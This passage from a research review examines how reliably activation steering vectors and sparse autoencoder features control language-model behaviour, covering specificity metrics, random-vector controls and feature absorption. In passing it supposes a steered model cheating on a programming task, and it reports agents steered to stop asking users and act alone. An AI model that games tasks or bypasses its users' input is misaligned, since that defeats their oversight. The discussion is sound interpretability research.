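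Seven kinds of training prompt produced steering vectors with cosine similarities between them as low as 0.07, but the vectors steered about equally well. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, suggests that steering is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six newer models and 38 sets of questions. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

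SNR = |μ|² / (V₊ + V₋)

Here |μ| is the length of the mean difference, and V₊ and V₋ are the total variances within the two groups. In each model, the correlation between this ratio and steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82. Across all models, it was still 0.74 after adjusting for dataset differences, and the same after adjusting for layer differences.

This is consistent with the finding that good detectors can steer badly. Sadeghi and Becker compared different directions for the same concept, while Bhattarai and Alhanai compared different concepts, each with its own mean difference. A concept with well-separated activations may be easier to steer even if its best detector is not its best steering direction.

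Vector length may also explain part of the correlation between signal-to-noise ratio and steerability. A longer mean difference raises the ratio and, unless researchers rescale the vector, changes the activations more at the same steering strength. However, the alignment of the individual differences with the vector, which does not depend on length, predicted steerability almost as well.

To find out why separation matters, Bhattarai and Alhanai made artificial activations with a known concept direction. The separation ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched that direction. They warn that their evidence is correlational and that a third factor could cause both good separation and good steering. Nobody has shown that increasing the separation would make a concept easier to steer.

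### What happens as the strength grows?

A slope summarizes a steering effect well only if the effect grows in proportion to the steering strength. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports dose-response curves in which it doesn't. When a behavior is already close to its maximum, more steering can barely increase it, so the slope depends on which strengths the researcher chose. The paper therefore recommends comparing the strengths that two settings need to produce the same effect.

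Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved for a simplified language model that the probability of most tokens rises and then falls as the strength increases. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that only three words can come next, and that each unit of strength adds 0 to the score of "the", 1 to "nice" and 2 to "lovely". If their scores start at 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are:

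| Next word | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 86.7% | 33.3% | 1.6% |
| "nice" | 11.7% | 33.3% | 11.7% |
| "lovely" | 1.6% | 33.3% | 86.7% |

A word becomes more likely as long as its push is larger than the probability-weighted average push across all words. "Nice" peaks at α = 2, when "lovely" has become likely enough to raise that average to 1, the same as the push on "nice". The combined probability of the two positive words keeps rising, from 13% to 67% to 98%. A researcher who counted only "nice" would conclude that the effect reverses, even though it holds for the positive words as a group.

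The strength at which a steering effect peaks depends on the model's starting scores, which vary by prompt, so no single strength is best for every prompt. Experiments on eleven models mostly showed the predicted pattern for tokens and an S-shaped rise for concepts. When the steering strength α is near zero, the model's loss on ordinary text increases in proportion to α², so doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the increase.

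At extreme strengths, the steering vector outweighs everything else in the activation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that the next-token probabilities then depend only on the vector. The effect is the same for every prompt, but the model can't do anything useful with it.

The strength needed to change behavior also varies between features. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured the lowest strength at which each of many SAE features raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, most features needed strengths between 2 and 10, and 12 of 100 never produced that increase, even at a strength of 20. In Gemma 2 9B, 2 of 75 features never produced it in layer 20, compared with 46 of 100 in layer 36.

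In Llama 3.1 8B, all 300 selected features reached the threshold. This doesn't establish good control, because Khan and colleagues did not steer with random directions for comparison, and any strong enough disturbance might have made the model refuse more often. They also tested only positive strengths.

### A disclaimer that disappears at both ends

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering that feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen treat this as one cell in a "steering grid". The columns are different strengths, and the rows are the single feature, several features together, and random directions of matched size.

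They applied the grid to a feature in Qwen3 1.7B with the label "AI self-disclaimer", which is active on phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts". The model answered eight questions about itself, such as whether it is sentient, 12 times at each strength:

| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
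| Variety of words, relative to no steering | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Answers with intact text | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Answers that a standard check flags as broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

Turning the feature up removed the disclaimers, which should not have happened if the feature controlled them. At +500, the model instead wrote like a philosopher, describing itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". At +1000, it repeated such phrases endlessly. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that disclaimers and contemplation are two surface forms of the same direction.

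The label may have been too narrow. Two new labeling models, given the feature's most active texts, both described introspective reflection, and neither mentioned disclaimers. Under that description, the direction's effect is more consistent. Turning it up raised the number of introspective words from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100. Disclaimers may follow the same pattern as "nice" in the three-word example, becoming common at moderate strengths until something more extreme replaces them. But only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were intact, so this is weak evidence for a second coherent voice.

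A feature in Gemma 2 2B gave cleaner text, with almost 89% of answers intact at a steering strength of −200. At that strength, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, while the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%. The 61% with a disclaimer therefore also used "we", although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe one voice as replacing the other.

Two other Qwen features show why it matters to measure an effect across the full range of strengths. One made philosophical words more common as its strength increased, with only a small drop at the top of the range. At +1000, 89% of the other feature's outputs were word loops or nonsense, which made its effect seem to reverse.

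They also screened the 50 features most closely tied to introspective answers, using a rule fixed in advance. The rule flagged only one, whose output was repeated words separated by commas, and it missed the disclaimer feature. We therefore can't use the screen to estimate how common such changes of voice are.

### When other features are missing

Suppressing the disclaimer feature leaves recipes intact only if two other features are not suppressed too. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed the disclaimer feature, a philosophy feature and a feature for wonder one at a time at −500, and each had little effect on recipes or instructions for changing a tire. When they suppressed all three together, some answers kept their format but lost their content. One recipe listed its ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+".

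Adding three vectors also makes a larger change than adding one. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore compared conditions that changed the length and direction of the activation by about the same amount, and counted answers with meaningless codes like the one in the recipe:

| Change to the activations | Answers with placeholder codes |
|---|---|
| Three features together at −500 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
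| Philosophy feature alone at −1000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| 50 random directions at −1000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
| Five other sets of three features at −500 | 0 of 360 |

The size of the change alone can't explain the codes, since random directions rarely produced them. The comparison with the single feature is less certain, because the two confidence intervals overlap slightly. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing one feature at matched size did about as much damage as suppressing three, which suggests size explained that difference. The contrast with random directions held in all three models, although random directions also did some damage.

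### Broken text that passes the checks

The standard check in the disclaimer table flags an answer if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word six times in a row or repeats a character 21 times in a row. It misses text that keeps reusing whole phrases. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen turned up all three features at +500, the check flagged none of the answers about recipes, engines and tires, although none was intact and their word variety was only 35% of normal.

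They measured variety by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. They counted an answer as intact if this ratio was above 0.6 and no run of five words appeared twice. They chose these thresholds themselves and have not compared them with human ratings.

Another common check measures how probable the steered text is under the unsteered model. This can score nonsense above coherent text, because repeated phrases are easier to predict than a coherent new voice. By this measure, the contemplative answers were 6.8 times as surprising as normal ones, while the comma-separated nonsense was 1.3 times as surprising. Khan and colleagues filtered out very short, very surprising or heavily repeated text, but their repetition rule caught only a single token appearing more than 15 times in a row, so repeated phrases could have passed.

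### Values and pointers

Even at a fixed strength, a feature's effect may depend on what the prompt is about. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same SAE feature in many contexts in Gemma 2 2B and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed:

Δ = scores without the feature − scores with the feature

They then compared the directions of these changes. If the average cosine between pairs is close to 1, removing the feature has nearly the same effect every time. They also looked for looser patterns, such as changes that all lie in a space of a few dimensions.

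Hoang and colleagues distinguish value-like features, which carry fixed information such as the country a city is in, from pointer-like features, which support an operation, such as copying, on whatever the prompt contains. Pointer-like features resemble pointers in a computer program, which hold the location of a value rather than the value itself.

Researchers looked for pointer-like features by selecting those active on at least 90% of the examples of a task, such as copying a word or applying a made-up rule. Removing nine of these features together lowered accuracy on one task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 94% on average. But of the 239 features selected across tasks and SAEs, only three had effects in one stable direction.

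Value-like features were only somewhat more regular. Among those with enough data, 14% to 36% had effects with some low-dimensional structure, depending on the type of SAE. But only 25 of 10,632 had one stable direction, so a feature can be value-like without having a constant effect.

A feature's overall effect can vary across contexts while its effect on one token stays constant. Suppose that removing a feature changes three token scores by (−1, −3, 0) in one context and (−1, 0, −3) in another. The cosine similarity between these changes is only 0.1, but the first score falls by exactly 1 both times. If the feature's name refers only to the first token, the named effect is the same in both contexts. Hoang and colleagues measured the overall effect, which matters for side effects but doesn't settle whether a narrower claim holds.

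The description matters even more for a pointer-like feature. A copying feature might raise the score of "apple" by 1 in a prompt where the next word should be "apple", and the score of "car" by 1 where it should be "car". Written as changes to those two scores, the effects are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine of 0. The claim that the feature promotes "apple" fails on the second prompt, but the claim that it promotes the word to be copied holds on both, with the same effect of 1.

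A pointer-like feature's effect can be invariant across prompts under one description but not another. The description under which it is invariant must say how to find the target from the prompt before anyone looks at the steered output. Otherwise a researcher could always defend a failed claim by saying that the feature does whatever it did in that context. Hoang and colleagues show that groups of features contribute to pointer-like operations, but they don't test whether each feature promotes the right target by a similar amount across prompts.

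### What a fair test varies

A claim that a feature controls a behavior should hold on new prompts and on reworded or reformatted ones, such as prompts with the answer letters swapped. Researchers should report the effect on each prompt as well as the average. They also need to steer at several strengths in both directions, because an effect that doesn't reverse when the steering direction does may come only from disturbing the model's activations.

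The same steering strength can be much larger relative to the activations in one model than in another. The activations that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered had an average length of about 1,577 in Qwen and 35 in Llama, so a strength of 10 is tiny in Qwen but substantial in Llama. Researchers should therefore report strength relative to the length of the activations.

The effect of steering also depends on the layer and token positions steered, so a result from one setup may not hold in another. Tan and colleagues chose the layer that worked best on a separate set of questions and steered only the last token of the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered every token of the prompt, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also steered every token of the answer as the model generated it.

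*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) shows how to present such a test. It plots how often models agree with users to please them at positive and negative steering strengths, next to a band of results from ten random vectors. It leaves out settings where the output became incoherent. Researchers who do this should also report how much they left out, because their claims can't extend to strengths at which they discarded the failures.

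The number of acceptable failures depends on the claim. Suppose a vector makes 70 out of 100 hotel reviews one point more cheerful and 30 one point gloomier. The average rises by 0.4 points, so "this vector makes reviews more cheerful on average" is true, but someone who wants to steer one particular review can't rely on the vector. If all 30 failures are complaints about prices, a researcher can exclude such reviews from the claim, but then has to test the narrower claim on new reviews.

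Even if a steering vector works on all 100 new prompts tested, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. That might be acceptable for steering hotel reviews, but it may not be for a vector meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests, especially since attackers will search for the prompts on which it fails.

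## Does steering change only the named concept?

A steering vector that makes every hotel review more cheerful may also make the reviews shorter, less formal or less accurate, and a researcher who scores only cheerfulness won't notice these other changes.

RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark, tests one-to-one specificity by checking whether an intervention can change one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city is in, without changing others, such as its language. Suppose a researcher gets a model to answer that Paris is in Japan. If the model still answers that people in Paris speak French, the change was specific. If it now answers "Japanese", the researcher may have replaced all of the city's attributes, or the model may have inferred the language from the new country.

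In *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic steered a model using 29 features related to social bias. They found a moderate range of steering strengths that preserved the model's general abilities, but some features had off-target effects, changing kinds of bias that their labels did not mention. A test of general ability would not reveal these effects, because a model's biases can change while its exam scores stay the same.

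### Dividing the target effect by everything else

To put a number on specificity, researchers divide the change in the target by the changes in the other properties they measured. They can divide by the sum of the other changes, by the largest one or by the average. Suppose a vector raises cheerfulness by 3 points, and a researcher also measures eight other properties on the same scale:

| Changes in the eight other properties | Target ÷ sum | Target ÷ largest | Target ÷ average |
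|---|---|---|---|
| All eight change by 1 | 0.375 | 3 | 3 |
| One changes by 8, the rest by 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 3 |

Only the middle column distinguishes a vector with many small side effects from one that mainly affects something else. The first column also depends on how many properties the researcher measures, because every property that changes at all lowers the score. A score of 0.3 can therefore be good under one definition and very poor under another.

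### Features that look separate but do not steer separately

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether features that seem separate when researchers read them also have separate effects. They used a grammar to generate about 383,000 sentences, each with a known voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained several types of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B for these sentences. In some training sets, they made two concepts correlate, for example by making positive sentences more often about science.

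The SAEs did well by the usual reading measures. Most features responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over many features. Adding features to a probe kept helping noticeably until it had at least ten.

For steering, Mueller and colleagues chose the feature with the largest estimated effect on each concept and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. Probes on the model's last layer then measured how the log-odds of every concept changed, where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). They calculated two scores:

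selectivity = change in the target ÷ sum of changes in other concepts, all from steering the target's feature

independence = change in the target from its own feature ÷ sum of changes in the target from other concepts' features

Both use absolute changes and leave out other values of the same concept, because a sentence that becomes more positive should become less negative.

Steering usually changed the target concept as intended, but it also changed many unrelated concepts. For the three SAE types in the main comparison, average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in 11 of 12 settings, and 0.62 in the other. A score of 0.3 would mean that the eight other values in the sum changed, on average, about two fifths as much as the target. The best single features scored between 0.61 and 2.74, so some were fairly selective. Sparse shift autoencoders, which provably recover concepts under certain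 assumptions, had the same problem. Making two concepts occur together in training had little effect on most of the scores.

Each probe performed at chance on the other three concepts in ordinary sentences, so the side effects don't simply come from probes that confuse concepts. However, setting a feature to five times its normal maximum produces activations that no ordinary sentence would, and the probes may be less reliable on them. The experiment also didn't check whether the text itself changed.

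Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. The sum of the two separate effects predicted the combined effect almost exactly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of at least 0.93. They conclude that the features act on separate subspaces, but additive effects don't require this. If the later layers only added up the entries of the activation, the effects of two features would add up even if both had the same direction. Still, someone who has measured each feature's side effects can use the result to estimate what both will do together.

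### Five traits and one axis

The same problem appears in AI agents. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) tried to control five traits of Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference. For each trait, Yap trained a probe on SAE features and converted it into a steering vector. The model then worked through 50 tasks in which it could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help.

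Yap measured every vector's effect on all five traits, using counts of the model's actions. The effects are in units of Cohen's d:

d = (average with steering − average without) ÷ standard deviation

The specificity ratio divides a vector's effect on its own trait by its largest effect on another trait, ignoring signs. None of the five vectors had a ratio above 1:

| Vector | Effect on its own trait | Largest effect on another trait | Ratio |
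|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 (tool use) | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.62 | 0.68 (autonomy) | 0.91 |
| Deference | −0.52 | 0.75 (tool use) | 0.69 |
| Persistence | −0.52 | 1.29 (autonomy) | 0.40 |
| Risk-taking | 0.40 | 1.29 (autonomy) | 0.31 |

All five vectors made the model count as more autonomous and less deferential. Yap concludes that they mostly move the model along a single "agency" axis, from asking the user to acting alone. Two moved their own trait in the wrong direction. Adding the deference vector made the model ask the user less often, and adding the persistence vector made it give up sooner.

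Some of this pattern comes from the measurements. A run counted as autonomous if the model never asked the user anything, and as deferential if it asked at least once, so each score is the opposite of the other. This means an autonomy or deference vector could never have a ratio above 1, however specific it was. Yap acknowledges the overlap and points to the tool-use and risk scores, which come from separate counts. But even without the mirrored score, neither vector's ratio would exceed 1, because both affected tool use more than their own trait.

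The autonomy score also counts a model that does nothing as autonomous. The persistence and risk vectors had the largest effects on this score, but neither significantly increased the use of other tools, so they may have stopped the model from asking without making it act. "Agency" seems a reasonable name for what the autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors have in common, but too broad for what the persistence and risk vectors do.

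The mix of tools the model called also differed between the vectors. With the autonomy vector, 48% of its tool calls ran code, compared with none before steering. With the tool-use vector, which Yap applied at a higher strength, 88% were web searches. So the vectors have distinct effects, though not the ones their names describe.

The five vectors were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of at most 0.086. Most belong to different layers, which makes the angles hard to interpret, but the tool-use and risk vectors come from the same layer and had a cosine of −0.065. Different directions can evidently push a model towards the same behavior, so a researcher can't show that a vector changes only the named concept by checking that it doesn't overlap with another vector.

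### What a random direction does

Yap compared the steered model only with the unsteered one. At a strength of 3, the tool-use vector was 12.8 times the typical size of the residual stream. A vector that large might make a model ask fewer questions whatever its direction, which is why researchers also steer with random vectors of the same size.

A random direction does not leave behavior unchanged, though. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steered OLMo-3.1-32B while it wrote stories. A language model marked the main events in each story and noted whether they changed a character's inner life, the relations between characters or the outside world. An event could count as more than one kind. The steering direction came from a probe that predicted whether the next event would be social. With 100 stories in each condition, the average share of social events changed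 by the following number of percentage points:

| Steering | Strength 16 | Strength 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Towards social events | +17.1 | +26.1 |
| Away from social events | −24.4 | −32.7 |
| Random direction | −6.6 | −7.8 |

The random direction lowered the share of social events at both strengths, and neither 95% confidence interval included zero. If we subtract its effect at strength 16, steering towards social events has an effect of 23.7 points instead of 17.1, and steering away has an effect of 17.8 points instead of 24.4. The subtraction therefore changes which way of steering appears to work better.

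This subtraction is valid only if the random direction's effect is typical of disturbance in general, and one direction is not enough to establish that. Jung and colleagues used the same random vector throughout and only added it. If subtracting the vector had also reduced social events, general disturbance would be the likely cause. An increase would mean that this particular vector happens to affect social events.

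In a pilot with Gemma 4 31B at strength 8, steering towards social events lowered their share by 11.7 points, and steering away from them lowered it by 13.9 points. Most of the stories had become incoherent. A researcher who tested only steering away might have mistaken this disturbance for control.

A steering direction can beat a random one and still affect concepts other than the one it is named for. In OLMo, steering towards social events reduced the share of events that changed the outside world by 9.8 points at strength 16 and by 24.5 points at strength 32. The reduction at strength 32 was almost as large as the increase in the share of social events. As the strength doubled, the ratio of the target effect to the largest side effect fell from about 1.8 to 1.1.

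### When the control has an arbitrary sign

Subtracting a random direction's effect from a vector's effect can also make the vector look more specific than it is. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered six models along a learned direction that separates correct from incorrect answers. They measured the effect as the percentage-point drop in error rate on 617 TruthfulQA questions when the steering strength went from −5 to +5. One control was a random direction, and the other, an "orthogonal" control, was a random direction with its component along the learned direction removed. They define specificity as the learned direction's effect minus the orthogonal control's.

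| Model | Learned | Random | Orthogonal | Specificity | Specificity with the control reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 | 7.3 | −1.7 |

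The last column is a recalculation. A random vector is equally likely to point in either direction, and reversing it swaps the results at −5 and +5, so an effect of −4.5 becomes +4.5. In Gemma, this would change the reported specificity from 7.3 to −1.7 without any change to the learned direction. The absolute sizes of the effects are more informative, and in Gemma both controls moved the error rate more than the learned direction did.

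None of the three Gemma effects is clearly different from zero, since with 617 questions the standard error of such a difference is about 2.8 points if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. The results therefore don't show that random directions have strong effects in Gemma. The two controls are also nearly the same kind of vector, because a random direction is already almost at right angles to the learned one. For Qwen2 7B, the learned direction's effect is large compared with both controls, so the evidence that it controls behavior is much stronger.

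Researchers can avoid the problem by using many random directions and comparing absolute effects. If the learned direction were no different from the random ones, it would have the largest effect of all with a probability of

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the number of random directions. With one random direction this is 50%, and it takes 19 to get down to 5%. Galeone and colleagues used 100 when they removed code-fence marks.

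Comparing the sentiment vector with even 100 random directions only makes disturbance an unlikely explanation, so researchers still have to compare the sentiment vector with vectors for related concepts, such as formality.

### A model whose features are known

Nobody has a complete list of what a vector could change in a language model. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, avoided this problem with a toy model that compresses 32 artificial features into eight numbers and then reconstructs them. The model learned to represent 22 of the features well. Bal trained SAEs with 128 units on the eight numbers and matched each feature to the unit with the most similar direction. The specificity score is a unit's effect on its matched feature divided by its average effect on the others.

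In the better of two SAEs, the median score was 134 for ablation and 38 for steering. These scores are much higher than those from language models, partly because of the formula, which divides by the average effect on the 31 other features. Dividing by the sum of those effects instead reduces the median for steering to 1.2. This is still well above the typical selectivity that Mueller, Lee and colleagues found, although they measured different quantities.

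Two features in the better SAE had nearly perfect matches that never became active. The toy model stored features 1 and 8 as opposite directions, and the SAE used a single unit for both. A unit's activity can't be negative, so this one was active whenever feature 1 was present and never for feature 8. Ablating it had no effect on feature 8, because there was no activity to remove. But steering with a negative value turned on feature 8 with a specificity of 310, one of the highest scores in the study.

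Here ablation and steering lead to opposite conclusions about the same unit. The steering score may also make the intervention look more selective than it is, because steering towards feature 8 also suppresses feature 1. When feature 1 is absent, its output is already zero and can't go lower, so this side effect appears only on inputs that contain feature 1. The hotel example could have the same problem. If we tested a vector that suppresses complaints on reviews without any, it would seem free of side effects, and we would learn little about what it does to reviews that contain complaints.

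In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched units never activated when their feature was present. In the abstract, Bal describes this as 77% of the features that pass a standard similarity threshold, but some of the 22 matches fall below it. In a later rerun, 18 features passed the threshold, and three of them had inactive units.

Bal then applied the test to GPT-2 small and 83 concepts. Only seven concepts matched an SAE unit closely enough, even with a lower threshold than in the toy model. Their median specificity was 1.6 for ablation and 2.2 for steering, where 1 means that the target changed no more than the other concepts did on average. Both confidence intervals included 1. One SAE unit was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so picking units by similarity would have meant steering all eight with the same unit.

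### Can side effects be predicted?

Measuring side effects for tens of thousands of features would take a lot of computation. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tries to predict them from properties that researchers can calculate without steering. These include how close a feature's direction is to other features' directions, which features tend to be active with it, and how strongly its direction affects the next-token scores.

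Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and counted how many features in a later layer changed by more than a small threshold. A simple regression on the precalculated properties predicted the ranking of these counts for features not used to fit it, with rank correlations of 0.56 in GPT-2 small, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.38 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B.

The practical gains were smaller. Duan used the predictions to choose a "clean" and a "messy" group of new features and steered both on new texts. To make the groups comparable, Duan divided the number of changed features by the size of the effect on the next-token scores. This ratio was lower in the clean group by 26% in Llama, 13% in GPT-2 and 4% in Gemma, but did not differ significantly between the groups in Pythia. The property that predicted best also differed between models, so researchers have to steer some features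 in each new model before they can predict the rest.

Duan's count includes every feature that changes, even those that should. Turning up a coffee feature should affect later features for cups and cafés, but the method counts these as side effects, just as it would a feature for legal contracts. The method can help researchers avoid features with broad effects, but it doesn't use the features' labels, so a feature with a very narrow effect on something unrelated to its name could still count as clean.

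### Emotion concepts in Claude

Researchers at AI companies also make claims about what concepts do inside much larger models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotion concepts, and explore the implications for behavior relevant to alignment. Anthropic's post of the same title (2026) suggests that because training pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits, they may naturally develop internal machinery that imitates parts of human psychology.

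Finding a representation of each emotion does not show that each has its own effect on behavior. Specificity is hard to establish for emotions because they resemble each other in several ways. Suppose that steering a model towards "desperate" made it cheat more often on a programming task, and that none of 100 random directions did. The increase would then be unlikely to come from merely disturbing the model's activations, but "afraid" and "angry" might increase cheating just as much. If they did, the evidence would support only a claim about unpleasant or intense emotions in general.

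To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to steer with other emotions at matched strengths, including mild unpleasant ones and intense pleasant ones. They would also have to measure behaviors other than cheating. If turning "desperate" down made the model cheat less but also give up sooner on hard problems, a developer would need to know about both effects before steering this way.

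## Is a single feature the right unit for the claim?

Suppose that turning up one SAE feature makes hotel reviews slightly more cheerful, but turning it up together with four others makes them much more cheerful. Saying "this feature represents positive sentiment" would attribute the combined effect of five features to one. A single feature is too small a unit for that claim by the standard of proportionality. In other cases the feature's label is wrong, as when the feature labeled "references to coffee" depended on the letters "coff".

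### How SAEs divide up a concept

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied how SAEs represent the first letter of a word in Gemma 2 2B. One SAE had two units for words that start with L, one for the lowercase letter and one for the capital. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it tends to increase with SAE size. It does little harm if people notice both units, but someone who ablates only the lowercase unit and tests the model on "London" will probably find no effect.

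Feature splitting doesn't always reflect anything in the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Makelov and others on artificial data with exactly two clusters. A randomly built SAE with 1,000 units did better on the training objective than the best SAE with two units.

Absorption is harder to notice. In layer 3, Chanin and colleagues found a unit that is active on most words that start with S. It is not active on "short", although the model can spell that word. A separate unit for "short" is active instead.

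The sparsity penalty explains why. Let v₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and v₂ the direction for everything else about "short", both of length one and at right angles to each other. The activation on "short" is v₁ + v₂, and the SAE can rebuild it perfectly in two ways:

two units: 1 × v₁ + 1 × v₂, with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2

one unit: √2 × (v₁ + v₂)/√2, with a penalty of √2 ≈ 1.41

The second way has a lower training loss, so training favors a "short" unit that contains the S direction, while the S unit stays inactive on "short".

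In the real SAE, the "short" unit's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the S unit's. But the "short" unit was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much of the S direction as the S unit. Ablating the "short" unit on the word "short" lowered the score for the letter S by more than 6 relative to the average of the other letters, while no other unit had an effect as large as 0.5. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from the unit before ablating it, the large effect disappeared.

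The S unit doesn't activate on "short", so ablating it has no effect. A researcher might conclude that the model doesn't use a direction for S on this word, when the SAE has stored it elsewhere. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. Average rates reached about 35% of the words that a probe classified correctly, but this figure depends on thresholds they set by hand, and they tested only first letters.

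Retraining an SAE can also change its units. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five SAEs on the same layer of an image model from different random starting points. Li matched the features of each pair of SAEs by direction, ablated each feature and its match separately, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output:

error = |change from match − change from original|² / |change from original|²

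Li summed both parts over a set of images and counted a match as successful if the error was at most 0.25. Across three combinations of model, layer and SAE size, 12% to 70% of matches succeeded, and none did when Li shuffled them. A causal claim about one unit may therefore fail for its closest counterpart in another SAE of the same network. Shi and colleagues review evidence that units which don't reappear after retraining often lie in subspaces that do. In those cases the subspace may be a better unit for the claim.

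### When removing one feature changes nothing

Even if an SAE finds the right features, testing them one at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose two features are both active on cheerful prompts and inactive on neutral ones. The model might need only one of them to write cheerfully, or it might need both:

| The model writes cheerfully if | Cheerful prompt, remove one | Cheerful prompt, remove both | Neutral prompt, turn up one | Neutral prompt, turn up both |
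|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least one is active | No change | Not cheerful | Cheerful | Cheerful |
| both are active | Not cheerful | Not cheerful | No change | Cheerful |

In the first row, the features are redundant, so ablating either one alone suggests that it does nothing. In the second row, steering with either feature alone suggests that it does nothing. A researcher who uses only one of these tests will miss one kind of cause.

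A null result for a single feature is hard to interpret. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight selected features of an aircraft classifier one at a time, across the whole image. None of these changes made the classifier choose a different aircraft. The features might be redundant, or the classifier might hardly use them. Suppressing all eight together would help distinguish these explanations.

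In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found two features in Gemma 3 4B that affect whether the model speaks as a character or as an assistant describing one. Suppressing either feature made the model sound more like an assistant, and suppressing both had the strongest effect. But they had discarded all features that had no consistent steering effect on their own, so their method would miss features that work only in combination.

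### Do groups steer better than single features?

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) grouped features that are active together. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts about the capital, currency and language of ten countries, and recorded the five most active SAE features at each token in every layer. They linked two features in neighboring layers if their activity across the prompt correlated above 0.9. After dropping features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text, they treated each connected set as a group.

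Labels would not have been enough to find these groups, since none of the groups from prompts about Spain contained a feature whose label mentioned Spain. Deng and colleagues instead ablated the groups and looked at how the model's answers changed. When they ablated the China group on a prompt about China's capital, the most likely answers became the capitals of other countries.

To steer the model, they ablated the group for the country in the question and turned up the group for another country. They did the same for the type of fact, and for both at once. As a comparison, they used only the feature in each group whose ablation changed the next-token probabilities most:

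| What they changed | Whole groups | Single best feature |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 96% | 83% |
| Type of fact | 93% | 83% |
| Both | 90% | 75% |

Each percentage is the share of cases in which the model gave the answer for the new country, the new type of fact, or both. Deng and colleagues conclude that the model represents concepts across populations of features. The gap supports this, but a single feature was enough in at least three quarters of cases.

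Two details may have widened the gap. Deng and colleagues chose the best single feature by ablation, which underestimates redundant features, so another feature might have steered better. Changing a whole group also disturbs the model more than changing one feature, and their main comparison doesn't include other groups of the same size.

The country groups were fairly specific. Ablating them left accuracy at 100% on other country questions and on verb tasks, and at 93% on translation. The method worked less well for verb tasks such as forming the past tense or finding a synonym. Steering from one verb to another succeeded only 48% of the time, and ablating the verb groups lowered accuracy on all three kinds of task to between 63% and 73%.

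### One attention head or all 32?

Researchers face the same choice of unit with attention heads, which work in parallel within a layer. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), Robbani looked for information about demographic groups in Mistral 7B, which has 32 heads in each layer. The prompts described a person by two attributes, such as race and religion. Robbani measured how far apart the groups were in real answers to Pew Research Center surveys and in a head's output. For head 16 in layer 11, the rank correlation between the two sets of distances was between 0.33 and 0.67 for all six pairs of attributes.

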